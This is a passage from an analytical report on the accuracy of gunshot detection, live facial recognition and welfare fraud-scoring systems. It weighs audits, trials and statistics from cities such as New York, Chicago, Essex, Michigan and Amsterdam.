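Other evidence in the BDS report makes a precision close to 97 percent harder to believe. New York's alerts rise by 200 to 250 percent around July 4 and by 175 to 375 percent around New Year's Eve, while the share that police confirm falls. Fireworks are the most likely explanation, although some people also fire guns to celebrate. BDS also cites the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, which analyzed Boston's alerts and attributed 16 percent of them to fireworks, balloons, backfiring vehicles and other common sounds. If that figure is right, precision in Boston was at most 84 percent.

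The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police responses to 4,556 of them, or 9.1 percent, led to a report of a crime that probably involved a gun. The share rises to 10.9 percent if the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome are excluded. It would have been 26 percent if all of those alerts had involved gun crimes.

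Many of the alerts with no recorded outcome may be duplicates. The inspector general's analysis included 8,379 alerts that dispatchers had marked as duplicates, almost the same as the number with no outcome. If these are largely the same alerts, 10.9 percent is the better figure.

A report of a gun crime is also different from evidence of the gunshot that triggered the alert. Officers might find shell casings but be unable to charge anyone, or stop someone nearby who is carrying an illegal gun but has not fired it. The inspector general counted illegal possession, so the figure could overstate or understate confirmed gunfire. The inspector general concluded only that responses to alerts "rarely produce documented evidence of a gun-related crime". Matthews and colleagues go further and write that police found no evidence of a gun crime after 45,620 alerts, but that total includes the 8,346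 with no recorded outcome.

### Tests with real guns

A staged trial avoids the problem of unresolved alerts. In December 2018, Pittsburgh police fired three handguns into a bullet trap at nine places around the city, in single shots and bursts of three. Calhoun and colleagues report that ShotSpotter detected all 162 single shots and bursts and located 96.9 percent of them within 25 meters. This is good evidence that the sensors and location software can work in a city with hills and loud echoes.

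The Pittsburgh test is weaker evidence of recall across a whole city over a year. If its 162 successful trials were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the miss rate at no more than about 2 percent. But 18 trials took place at each of nine locations, with the same buildings and sensors each time. If each location counts as a single trial, the miss rate could be as high as 28 percent. Light wind and Pittsburgh's unusually high density of sensors may also have made detection easier. The testers made no gunshot-like noises, so the test did not measure false alerts.

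Calhoun and colleagues write that ShotSpotter routinely tests its sensors before police start using them. But Matthews and colleagues report that a ShotSpotter vice president said in response to a subpoena that there had been no live-fire testing in any Chicago district. ShotSpotter's evidence has also been challenged in criminal trials.

Results in use have been mixed. Durham, North Carolina, tried ShotSpotter in three square miles of the city for a year. Axios' *How ShotSpotter did in Durham during its one-year pilot* (2024) reports that police confirmed 282 incidents of gunfire in the pilot area, 26 percent of which they knew about only from ShotSpotter. The system missed eight shootings with at least one victim. According to Government Technology, researchers at Cleveland State University concluded that ShotSpotter reliably identified when and where guns were fired in Cleveland but rarely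 helped investigations.

### Pittsburgh's audit

SoundThinking cites a Pittsburgh audit in its favor. The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) compared alerts with 911 calls about gunfire from 2018 to 2023 and found that 63 percent of alerts and 61 percent of calls were "productive".

The 63 percent figure is much higher than New York's or Chicago's because the auditors used a broader definition. They counted an outcome as productive if officers made an arrest, wrote a report, or recorded that no report was needed. In the city's records, 45 percent of alerts ended with no report needed, 16 percent led to a report, and fewer than 1 percent led to an arrest. Officers closed another 25 percent as unfounded. Because the 63 percent includes alerts that ended with no report needed, it is not an estimate of precision.

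The comparison with 911 calls is more useful. Fourteen percent of the calls led to a report and 24 percent were unfounded, nearly the same as for alerts. By this evidence, Pittsburgh police had about as much reason to respond to an alert as to a call, and a low confirmed share is not unique to ShotSpotter. The comparison cannot show how often either source was right, since residents also mistake fireworks for gunfire.

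### Effects on response times and shootings

Even correct alerts do little good unless police learn something new from them or arrive sooner. In Durham's pilot area, police received 1,447 notifications of gunfire, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *ShotSpotter Evaluation* (2024). ShotSpotter alone accounted for 57 percent, 911 callers alone for 28 percent, and both for 15 percent. Police therefore received more than twice as many notifications as they would have from calls alone. But 91 percent of the alerts without a call did not lead to a crime report, according to Axios.

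The extra alerts take up officers' time. In New York, officers spent about 427 hours in June 2023 investigating alerts they did not confirm, even if only one officer attended each. In Chicago, Topper estimated that police made about 70 ShotSpotter-related dispatches a day, taking up 75 hours of officers' time, and said this may have delayed responses to other 911 calls.

Police often respond faster to alerts than to 911 calls. In June 2023 New York police reached alerts 1 minute and 38 seconds faster than 911 calls about shots fired outdoors. The five-minute difference suggested by public data relied on a figure for 911 calls that included robberies, burglaries and other emergencies. In Durham the median response time fell by 1.2 minutes, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham’s ShotSpotter Installation*. Pittsburgh's auditors did not measure arrival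 times, but found that officers set off about 63 percent sooner after an alert than after a 911 call. In Detroit, however, city data showed little difference, and on some calculations responses to alerts were slower, as Route Fifty's *As Detroit weighs renewal, ShotSpotter data raises cost-benefit questions* (2026) reports.

The study by Piza and colleagues in Chicago and Kansas City is the strongest evidence on what happens after an alert. They used more than 15 years of data to compare neighborhoods that had ShotSpotter with similar ones that did not, according to the Michigan Chronicle's *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*. In Kansas City, alerts came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident. Route Fifty's *What cities should know about ShotSpotter technology* (2024) puts the time saved at nearly 12 percent of the total for the police and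 ambulance responses and the trip to the hospital. But gun violence did not fall in either city, according to Northeastern Global News' *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn’t reduce crime*. Police did not solve a larger share of shootings either.

Gunshot detection might still save lives by getting help to victims faster. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate, published in a newspaper opinion article, that ShotSpotter saved about 85 lives a year in Chicago. The Crime Lab compared shootings on either side of police district boundaries. The share of victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower where police had ShotSpotter, against an overall rate of 17 percent. Applying that difference to 2,124 shootings in 2023 gives 85 lives. The researchers put the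 chance that ShotSpotter has this benefit at roughly three in four, well below the confidence scientists usually require.

A 2026 study of Detroit by Kinsman and colleagues raised the possibility that ShotSpotter discourages people from calling 911. *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, reports that gunshot-related calls fell by 42.1 percent after the city introduced the system, then began to recover over the following year. The study found no meaningful effect on response times or on arrests for shootings. In an interview with BridgeDetroit, the researchers said that calls initially fell by 47 percent and returned to their earlier level after about a year. In Pittsburgh, by contrast, 911 calls about gunfire were still about 50 percent lower in 2024 than in 2017.

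The recovery in residents' calls does not show, as the Ford School concludes, that ShotSpotter no longer alerts Detroit's police to more gunfire than residents do. Even if residents call as often as before, any correct alerts about shootings that nobody calls about still give the police additional information. The police chief objects that the study covers a period before the system's full introduction. Its data end in November 2022, before the 2023 expansion.

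The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compares the six months before Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024 with the six months after. In areas that had sensors, police responded to the most urgent calls, excluding those about gunshots, an average of 4.2 minutes faster after the shutdown. The project suggests this was because officers no longer had to spend time on alerts.

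SoundThinking objects that response times also improved by about two minutes in areas that never had sensors. It adds that the comparison is between summer and winter, when police have less crime to deal with, and that it leaves out calls about gunshots. The company's analysis of the project's monthly data found almost no difference between areas that had sensors and areas that never did in September 2024, and a large difference only from December.

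These objections are serious, but the project also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, which removes most of the seasonal effect. Response times fell by 2.36 minutes in areas that had sensors and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere. The 1.26-minute difference could be due to the shutdown, or to some other change in the high-crime areas where the city had installed sensors. Robert Vargas, who led the study, acknowledged that it was not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

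After the shutdown, violent crime fell by 11.3 percent in the areas where the sensors had been, and homicides fell by 32.1 percent. This counts against warnings that violence would rise, but it does not show that the shutdown made anyone safer, because the city also expanded violence prevention programs and the project did not isolate their effect.

### Where contracts stand

Cities have reached different decisions. Besides Phoenix, Savannah renewed its contract for three years in February 2026, according to Savannah City Council's *Authorize the City Manager to Execute a Contract* (2026). Government Technology's *Sacramento, Calif., Extends Use of Gunshot Detection Tech* reports that Sacramento approved a five-year extension. In New York, the Comptroller declined to register the NYPD's renewal in February 2025 because the new terms included an optional fourth year that the original contract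 did not allow. The audit's findings on accuracy played no part in that decision.

In May 2026, Chicago was considering gunshot detection bids from other companies, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Detroit's council voted 5–4 on June 30, 2026 to extend its contract, according to Dailey (2026) in *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to extend gunshot detection tech*. The extension runs until March 31, 2027. Detroit police are seeking bids for a replacement, and SoundThinking is competing for the work, according to Warren in *Detroit police will request bids to replace ShotSpotter tech*.

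## Does facial recognition perform in the street as it does in tests?

Live facial recognition seldom raises false alerts, either in tests or in use. The share of wanted people it misses is much less certain. Two independent studies measured the recall of the Corsight software that Essex Police uses, both at a threshold of 55. One found 89 percent and the other 51 percent.

### How live matching works

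Before a deployment, a police force draws up a watchlist of photographs of people who are wanted, missing or subject to court orders. Cameras on a van then film everyone who walks past. The software finds each face in the video, converts it into numbers describing its features, and compares these with the numbers for every photograph on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If the highest score reaches a set threshold, the software alerts an operator, who compares the two pictures and decides whether officers should approach the person.

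Corsight's scores run from 1 to 100. A score of 55 does not mean a match has a 55 percent chance of being right, and the same score from another company's software could mean something different.

As long as false matches are rare, doubling a watchlist roughly doubles the false positive rate, because each added photograph is another person a passerby might resemble. Recall hardly changes. The National Physical Laboratory used this relationship to produce its best-known figures. It measured a false positive rate of 0.17 percent with about 180,000 photographs on the watchlist, then divided by 10 to predict 1 false alert in 5,700 walks for a watchlist of 18,000, and by 100 to predict 1 in 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800. The last figure is the most relevant to Essex, where the police list watchlists of between 1,872 and 2,645 people for 16 recent deployments.

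These factors of 10 and 100 are easy to lose track of. The force's website gives the likelihood of a false alert as "less than 0.2%" and equates this with fewer than 1 in 57,000, but 0.2 percent is 1 in 500. In a press release, Corsight AI gives a false positive rate of 0.17 percent at standard settings and says that this comfortably beats police guidelines. The College of Policing suggests a maximum of 0.1 percent, so that rate would fail. The software meets the guideline only with watchlists smaller than the one in the test, but police do use smaller watchlists.

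### Two measurements of recall

The National Physical Laboratory's 89 percent figure comes from the 2022 video of 401 volunteers. University of Cambridge researchers tested the system in the street, having 188 actors walk past working cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). At a threshold of 55, the system recognized 50.7 percent of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update.

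The estimate of how many wanted people Essex's system missed depends heavily on which of these recall figures applies. The system raised 173 alerts in 22 deployments from April 2026. If every alert was correct, it missed about 21 wanted people who walked past at 89 percent recall, or about 168 at 51 percent.

The table compares the two designs. Its information on the Cambridge study comes from press reports and from a summary in *Equality impact assessment* by Jennings (2026), the officer who authorizes Essex's deployments.

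| | National Physical Laboratory | University of Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 401 volunteers, most making ten walks | 188 actors |
| Footage | Saved video from five deployments in London and Cardiff | Live cameras on police vans in Chelmsford |
| Season and light | July and August, bright sun | February; light not given |
| Instructions | Walk normally, but do not look down at a phone | Not given |
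| Watchlist photographs | Custody-style, taken the same day, without glasses | Not given |
| Software | Apollo 4 | Corsight; version not given |
| Chance to match | One walk, logged by a badge scan, even if the software found no face | Not given |
| Recall at a threshold of 55 | 89.3 percent | 50.7 percent |

Chance cannot explain a gap of 39 percentage points. With one result for each of 188 actors, the margin of error on the Cambridge figure would be about 7 points either way, or about 10 if only half of the actors were on the watchlist. A small error in setting the threshold cannot explain the gap either, because the laboratory still measured 83 percent recall at a threshold of 63.

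The laboratory's conditions certainly made recognition easier, but nobody has measured by how much. Place and weather matter too. The laboratory's recall varied between days of filming by more than chance would readily explain. All five days were sunny, so the video can't show how well recognition works on a dull February day.

Other explanations are guesses. Corsight changed its algorithm after the Cambridge findings, so the laboratory may have tested a better version than the one in the vans. The cameras may also have mattered, because two covered the street at each of the laboratory's sites and a match on either one counted as a success.

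The scores may help explain what went wrong in Chelmsford. In the laboratory's test, lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 raised recall only from 89 to 95 percent, which means that most correct matches scored well above 55. The Cambridge researchers recommended a lower threshold, but that would help much only if many correct matches in Chelmsford scored below 55. Distance, poor light or the angle of the head could have lowered the scores by making faces less clear.

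ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record advice that Essex Police bring the two research teams together to work out why their results differed. The force's later account of the studies, Essex Police's document on testing and thresholds, notes that environmental conditions affected both but does not explain the gap.

Limited evidence from a real deployment is closer to the Cambridge result. In Southend on October 19, 2024, the system raised five alerts, one of them false. Jennings reports that officers later reran the video at a threshold of 40, and the software flagged four more people. They looked like people on the watchlist, but officers could not be certain. If all four were correct matches, the system had originally found only four of at least eight wanted people, a recall of 50 percent or less. But the laboratory's rates would predict about eight false alerts at that threshold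 for a crowd and watchlist of this size, so some of the four may have been lookalikes.

### Differences between ethnic groups

Both studies found that the software recognized Black men best. According to Jennings, the Cambridge result means that if 100 Black and 100 White people on the watchlist passed the camera, the system would recognize about 10 more of the Black people. The difference between ethnic groups was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce one as large. The system also recognized men more often than women.

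In the National Physical Laboratory's test, recall at a threshold of 55 was 94 percent for Black men and 86 percent for White men. The laboratory concluded that the variation between groups was not statistically significant, but that does not show that recall is equal across groups. Recall was 90.8 percent for all Black volunteers and 87.6 percent for all White volunteers. Given the margins of error, the true difference could be from 1 point in favor of White people to 7 points in favor of Black people. At a threshold of 40, the measured difference was the same size, but the laboratory found the variation between ethnic groups significant. Some of the difference may come from the setting, because more Black volunteers took part on the day with the highest recall.

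Higher recall mainly affects people the police are looking for, while false alerts affect everyone else. At a threshold of 55, six of the laboratory's seven false alerts involved Black volunteers, but two people accounted for all six. At a threshold of 40, false alerts were common enough to compare groups. With 180,000 photographs on the watchlist, the false positive rate was 10.2 percent for Black women and 0.2 percent for White women.

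The Cambridge results on false alerts are harder to interpret. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If the system had been equally likely to misidentify anyone in the sample, at least four of the six would have been Black about 4 percent of the time. The Cambridge report called the pattern "unlikely to be due to chance alone". But Jennings writes that the same study found no disparity in incorrect identifications at a threshold of 55. Both statements could be right if most of the six errors occurred at lower thresholds.

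The laboratory calls the software "equitable" if differences between groups are not statistically significant, or if they are too small to matter to the people affected. A test that produces only seven false alerts will rarely find a significant difference, so unfair software could pass too. False matches also depend on who is on the watchlist. The laboratory used roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White faces, while Essex Police does not routinely record the ethnic makeup of its watchlists.

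### False alerts in Essex

By August 2025, Essex Police had deployed facial recognition 76 times. Jennings counts 2,586,230 faces, 350 positive alerts and four false ones. Three of the false alerts came between August 18 and August 26, after which the force stopped using the system.

Essex Police blames poor watchlist photographs for all four errors. That explanation fits the false alert of October 2024, when officers uploaded a thumbnail instead of the original picture. Corsight then reconfigured the software to reject such images, but on August 18 it accepted one of only 1.9 kilobytes. The photograph behind the August 23 alert was of reasonable quality, and the match scored 55.19, barely above the threshold. The photograph behind the August 26 alert was a large file but showed a missing child in profile, and the match scored 75.46.

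No false alert in the laboratory's test scored above 61. The test's watchlist consisted of custody photographs, in which people normally face the camera, so it could not have shown how the software handles a profile picture of a child. Raising the threshold to 63, where the laboratory found no false alerts, would not have prevented this false alert.

Jennings attributes the pause to both the false alerts and the Cambridge findings, but in Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, a spokesperson gave only potential bias as the reason. During the pause, Corsight said it had changed its algorithm to reduce the difference in recall between groups. The system now also rejects watchlist photographs in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide, and it tries to match a face in the video only once it reaches a resolution of 60 pixels, up from 50.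 These settings should reduce false alerts, but they could increase misses, for example when someone never comes close enough to the camera.

Deployments resumed in April 2026. By the company's account in Biometric Update, 22 of them scanned 353,000 faces and led to 57 arrests, with no false matches. The table compares both periods with the laboratory's predictions.

| Period | Faces scanned | False alerts predicted, watchlist of 18,000 | False alerts predicted, watchlist of 1,800 | False alerts reported |
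|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | 2,586,230 | 454 | 45 | 4 |
| From April 2026 | 353,000 | 62 | 6 | 0 |

At the laboratory's false alert rate of 1 in 57,000, the chance of no false alerts in 353,000 faces would be about 1 in 500, so the street results look better than the laboratory's. But the laboratory's rate comes from seven false alerts on three people, and the true rate could be several times lower.

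The absence of false alerts since April is weak evidence that the update helped. Before the pause, false alerts were already far rarer than predicted. At that earlier rate, there would be a 58 percent chance of no false alerts among 353,000 faces.

It is also unclear how many people the system scanned. The force's website gives "more than 108,000 faces" for the same 76 deployments that Jennings describes, which would mean 1 false alert in 27,000 faces, a worse rate than the laboratory results predicted. The 108,000 is probably a mistake, because the system scanned 39,401 faces in a single day in Southend. Other counts also conflict. BBC News' *Police tweak 'biased' facial recognition software* gives about 1.3 million faces for more than 40 deployments between August 2024 and February 2025. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*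 gives 383,356 match attempts for 38 deployments, nearly all in the same months.

One possible reason is that the Essex system counts some people several times as they walk past, while the laboratory counted each walk once. Counting more faces for the same number of people would make Essex's false positive rate look lower than the laboratory's, even if the software made just as many mistakes.

An operator compares the pictures for every alert, but 30 of the 173 alerts since April did not lead to an intervention by officers. Essex Police records a false alert when an operator or an officer decides that the system picked the wrong person, so a mistake could go unnoticed if the operator accepted the match and the person then disappeared into the crowd. Assuming all 143 interventions involved the right person, precision was between 83 percent, if the other 30 alerts were all wrong, and 100 percent,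 if they were all right. Even the lower figure is far above the 13 percent for gunshot alerts in New York. However, the force's list includes one unexplained "incorrect intervention" in a deployment with no incorrect alerts.

### The choice of threshold

The Cambridge researchers concluded that Essex could safely lower its threshold. The force kept it at 55 after consulting Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser. Taylor said that lowering it to 51 would raise recall by 1.7 percentage points, but that this was not necessarily worth a 0.23-point increase in false alarms.

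The increase of 0.23 points matches the laboratory's results for a watchlist of 180,000. With watchlists of about 2,200, the usual size in Essex, the increase would be about 0.003 points. Even so, a lower threshold could do more harm than good. The 16 deployments listed on the force's website scanned about 281,000 faces and raised 145 alerts. At the laboratory's rates, a lower threshold would have added about three correct alerts and eight false ones.

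This calculation depends on which study better reflects conditions in the street. Before the pause, Essex reported about a tenth of the false alerts that the laboratory's rate predicts, which would reduce the eight extra false alerts to about one. If recall is nearer 51 percent than 89 percent, a lower threshold could find many more wanted people. By the laboratory's standard, the software is also equitable at thresholds of 45 and 50 with a watchlist of 1,800.

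### What Essex knew before deployment

Essex Police began regular deployments in August 2024, before either study. That July, it had tested the system on its own officers and found no false positives at a threshold of 45, then chose 55 to be more cautious. According to a freedom of information response, the force had neither carried out nor commissioned any "formal or detailed" testing as of January 2025.

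In its first equality assessment, Essex Police promised to use a threshold of "0.6 or above", where it said false positives would be equally common in all groups. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses 'incoherent' facial recognition assessment* traced this figure to the National Physical Laboratory's test of NEC's NeoFace, which police in London and South Wales use. NeoFace is a different algorithm from the one Essex Police used and has its own scale of scores.

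Kent Police (2026) repeated the mistake when it planned to use the same Corsight system as Essex. Its January 2026 assessment still relied on the 0.6 threshold. It also called the October 2024 false alert the "first and only" one in Essex, although three more had occurred five months before the assessment.

The first assessment also repeated Corsight's claims about a benchmark run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit. According to Jennings, the comparison uses a threshold at which photographs of two different White men are wrongly matched 1 time in 1,000. At that threshold, Corsight's false match rate was 0.0005 for White women and 0.0011 for Black women. The company called the difference, 0.0006, the lowest "bias differential" of any algorithm in the test.

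Subtraction is a poor way to compare small error rates. In the company's figures, false matches were 2.2 times as common for Black women as for White women. If the rates had been 0.0006 and 0.000006, the difference would have been almost the same, but false matches would have been 100 times as common for one group as for the other.

Computer Weekly found nothing in NIST's public data to support the company's claim. NIST publishes the ratio of the highest to the lowest false match rate across groups defined by age, sex and place of origin. The ratio was 113 for Corsight and 5 for the best algorithm, and at least 21 algorithms did better than Corsight.

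The NIST figures also concern a different task, one-to-one verification, in which software compares a face with a single photograph, as at an airport passport gate. One false match in 1,000 comparisons may be acceptable there, but with 2,000 photographs on a watchlist, the same rate would produce about two false matches for every person who walked past. The NIST scientist Patrick Grother told Computer Weekly that false positives should rise in proportion to the size of the list if software searches by making separate one-to-one comparisons, though some developers use other methods.

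The National Physical Laboratory's result at a threshold of 55 equals about one false match in 100 million comparisons. Police therefore run Corsight's software at a much stricter setting than the one behind the company's NIST figures. The NIST benchmark is useful for comparing algorithms on the same photographs, but Corsight's figures from it do not predict recall in the street.

Corsight's other evidence came from a 2022 US Department of Homeland Security test of algorithms in high-traffic conditions with cameras of varying quality. Corsight's recall was 99.8 percent, but the test did not compare false positives between groups, according to Computer Weekly. When the company advertised that it had ranked first, the department replied, "We do not know what this claim, being ‘#1’ is referring to." Corsight's recall was lower on the London and Cardiff video, at 89 percent, and in Chelmsford,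 at 51 percent. The software versions may have differed, but recall fell as conditions became more like those in which Essex Police uses the software.

### London's early trials and recent results

The Metropolitan Police's early trials show that a system can have a tiny error rate per face and a very high one per alert. University of Essex researchers attended six trials in London and could verify only 8 of 42 matches. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) described the system as 81 percent inaccurate, and the force attacked the findings.

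The 81 percent figure counts all 34 unverified matches as wrong. The quietest deployment in the National Physical Laboratory's video drew a crowd of about 7,000. If all 34 matches were wrong and each of the six trials had drawn as many people, there would have been 34 false alerts among 42,000 faces, or about 1 in 1,200. The force could then have truthfully said that the software was wrong about fewer than 1 in 1,000 passersby, although four in five of its alerts were wrong. Both rates could be true because real targets were rare, as in the loud-bangs example.

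The Metropolitan Police now reports far better results. From September 2024 to September 2025, 203 deployments produced 2,077 alerts, 962 arrests and 10 confirmed false positives, according to morganhalewriter's *The Watching Cut*, so about 0.5 percent of alerts were known to be wrong. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that more than 470,000 people walked past fixed cameras in a Croydon pilot, with one false alert.

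Better software and stricter thresholds could explain much of this improvement, but the early and recent figures also treat unresolved alerts differently. The University of Essex researchers counted only verified matches as correct, while in the recent figures, only confirmed mistakes count as wrong. Arrests followed 46 percent of the recent alerts, but this doesn't measure precision, because officers may correctly identify someone and have no reason to arrest them. None of these figures includes the wanted people the cameras missed.

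### Searches of the national police database

Police also use facial recognition after a crime, to search custody photographs for the person in a picture such as a security camera still. Researchers writing in Policing Insight cite National Physical Laboratory data showing that a search of the police database returns the right identity in 99 percent of cases. But Biometric Update reports that in December 2025 the Home Office, which is responsible for policing, identified bias in the algorithm that searches the Police National Database.

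Both findings can be true. A search can return the right identity only if the person's photograph is in the database, so the 99 percent figure is a kind of recall. It does not measure how often the software suggests a lookalike when the person is not in the database, or whether this happens more often to some groups. Wilding and Booth describe one such mistake, in which police arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after the software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage.

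## Do fraud scores pick out fraud?

A fraud score can beat random checks and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Two scores also did worse in live use than in earlier tests. In a pilot of a UK housing benefit model, 64 percent of the high-risk claims that councils reviewed needed changing, but in live use only about a third did. In Amsterdam, a welfare model outperformed caseworkers in the city's own tests but did no better than them on real applications.

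### Accusing people and ranking them

Some systems apply a fixed rule and treat everyone it flags as owing money. In *The Shakedown State*, Eubanks (2022) describes the rule behind Robodebt, an Australian program to recover benefit overpayments. Robodebt divided a person's yearly earnings in the tax records by 26 to estimate their income for each two-week period. If the person had reported a different amount, the system assumed an overpayment.

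If someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, the rule would assign them an income of 1,000 dollars in every two-week period, including the 13 in which they truthfully reported earning nothing. The same error would affect anyone with uneven earnings. Nearly a million people received notices, and in May 2020 the government promised to repay 381,000 debts.

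Other systems learn which features were common among past claims that turned out to be wrong, then use them to score each new claim. Staff review the claims with the highest scores and make the decision themselves, so a false flag leads to a review instead of a debt. A review can also do harm. Amsterdam's investigators, for example, can demand bank statements and visit people's homes.

Agencies also choose cases for review with fixed rules, and even a simple one can work well. In 2019 DWP, the UK's benefits department, helped councils review self-employed people on housing benefit whose declared earnings had not changed for over 12 months. According to DWP's *A9/2020* (2020), a circular to councils, 75 percent of these reviews changed the claimant's entitlement. The learned score had a lower rate, 64 percent, but the rule's cases were easier to spot because few self-employed people earn exactly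 the same amount for more than a year.

### What counts as fraud

Many "fraud" scores predict something broader than fraud. The housing benefit score estimates the probability that a claimant's circumstances have changed. The 64 percent includes any change in entitlement, so it can include people who were underpaid. For live use, DWP's *Appendix A*, a set of answers to councils' questions, also counts a review as successful if the claimant does not reply and the council ends the claim. That claimant may have been committing fraud, moved away or been too ill to answer.

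Honest mistakes can also count. When DWP checks a random sample of claims for its annual statistics, it records an error if the payment is wrong by as little as 10 pence. In Amsterdam, the model looked for applications that were "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. An advisory council that included welfare recipients put fraud at around 3 percent of applications.

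The amount of fraud in an agency's records also depends on where its investigators have looked, which is a form of verification bias. Suppose two groups of 1,000 claimants each include 50 people committing fraud. If investigators check 400 people at random from the first group and 100 from the second, they will typically find 20 frauds in the first and 5 in the second. A model that treats everyone unchecked as honest will estimate that fraud is four times as common in the first group. A model trained only on the people investigated will correctly estimate a rate of 5 percent in both, but it will still reproduce any mistakes the investigators made, such as wrongly judging one ethnic group more often than another.

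### Michigan's automated accusations

From October 2013 to September 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that could find people guilty of fraud with no human review. Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* reports the results of a later review of the fraud findings. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the first two.

| How the agency decided | Fraud findings | Share wrong | Wrong findings | Precision |
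|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 | 15% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 | 56% |
| Both | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 | 30% |

Some accounts of MiDAS give an error rate of 93 percent, from an earlier review of only some of the cases. That figure and the overall rate of 85 percent can both be right if the cases reviewed later had a lower error rate. For example, if the earlier review covered half of the automated cases, an error rate of 77 percent in the other half would produce 85 percent overall.

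The lower error rate for cases with human involvement does not prove that people corrected the system's mistakes, because the agency may have given staff different kinds of cases. Staff may also hesitate to overrule a computer. Charette cites an automated system for rating veterans' disabilities that recommended much higher benefits than human raters would have approved. Staff overrode only 2 percent of its 1.4 million ratings.

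When a finding of fraud is wrong, the agency may still have overpaid someone who made an honest mistake. But in Michigan, MiDAS also flagged people for fraud who had never received unemployment benefits, and it apparently based some findings on missing or corrupt data. The notices it sent were so confusing that people could admit to fraud by accident. The agency has refused to explain exactly what went wrong, so outsiders cannot tell how many errors came from bad data and how many from the system's rules.

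The agency's early figures for MiDAS measured how many people it suspected and how much money it collected, not whether the accusations were true. By those measures, MiDAS looked like a success. The number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold, and the agency's income from fraud cases grew from around $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year. Michigan charged a penalty of 400 percent of the amount in dispute, so even false accusations could bring in a lot of money.

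### The UK housing benefit model

The housing benefit model allows a direct comparison between a pilot and live use. In the 2019 pilot, 16 councils reviewed claims that the model had scored as high or medium risk. Entitlement changed in 64 percent of the high-risk cases and 22 percent of the medium-risk cases. DWP concluded that the model was "a good predictor" of changes in circumstances and offered councils funding to review the 200,000 highest-scoring claims in the country.

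*DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, gives the results of three years of live use. The group obtained the data from DWP and found that only one in three people reviewed was receiving the wrong amount. The other two-thirds, roughly 200,000 people, were receiving the correct amount.

The group also writes that hundreds of thousands of innocent people go through these reviews every year, which seems too high given its own figures. It says the unnecessary reviews cost about £4.4 million. DWP paid councils £21.43 per review, so that sum would cover about 205,000 reviews, which matches the total for all three years.

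The table uses the same price to calculate how much councils' reviews cost for each change they found.

| | Reviews that led to a change | Reviews per change | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, medium risk | 22% | 4.5 | £97 |
| Pilot, high risk | 64% | 1.6 | £33 |
| Live use, high risk | about 33% | 3 | £64 |

The pilot therefore overestimated the success rate by a factor of about two. The score may still have been useful, since high-risk reviews in live use found more changes than medium-risk reviews in the pilot. But the rate for medium-risk claims may also have fallen in live use, and DWP's circular reports no randomly chosen comparison group from the pilot.

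The pandemic may account for part of the drop. DWP's *Appendix A* to its guidance on measuring councils' performance explains that fewer claimants found extra work or earned more from self-employment in 2020, so fewer awards needed reducing. That could account for a poor first year more easily than for three poor years.

Another likely cause is that the model predicts changes in circumstances, while a review is useful only if the council does not yet know about the change. For example, claims from tenants in supported housing, who receive care or supervision along with a home, get high scores because they are two to three times as likely to end and the payments are large. But a council that tracks these tenancies closely already knows when someone leaves. Councils told DWP that a large proportion of their high-risk cases were people on Universal Credit, most of whom lived in supported housing.

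The model's scores also did not reflect recent reviews, so a claim that a council had just checked could appear near the top of the next month's list. DWP let councils skip claims they had reviewed in the previous 12 months and move down to the next highest score, where changes should be less common. The pilot may also have benefited from finding changes that had gone unreported for years, which later reviews of the same claims could not find again.

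### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took much more care than Michigan. The Dutch government had recently wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The city wanted a model that would send fewer welfare applicants to investigators, find more applications with real problems and treat different groups fairly. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes an investigation of the project, Smart Check, by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

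The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as total assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. It also chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to these facts. The model gave each applicant a score, and the city referred anyone who scored above 0.56 to an investigator.

Before using the model on live cases, Amsterdam ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four ways of comparing the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

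| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
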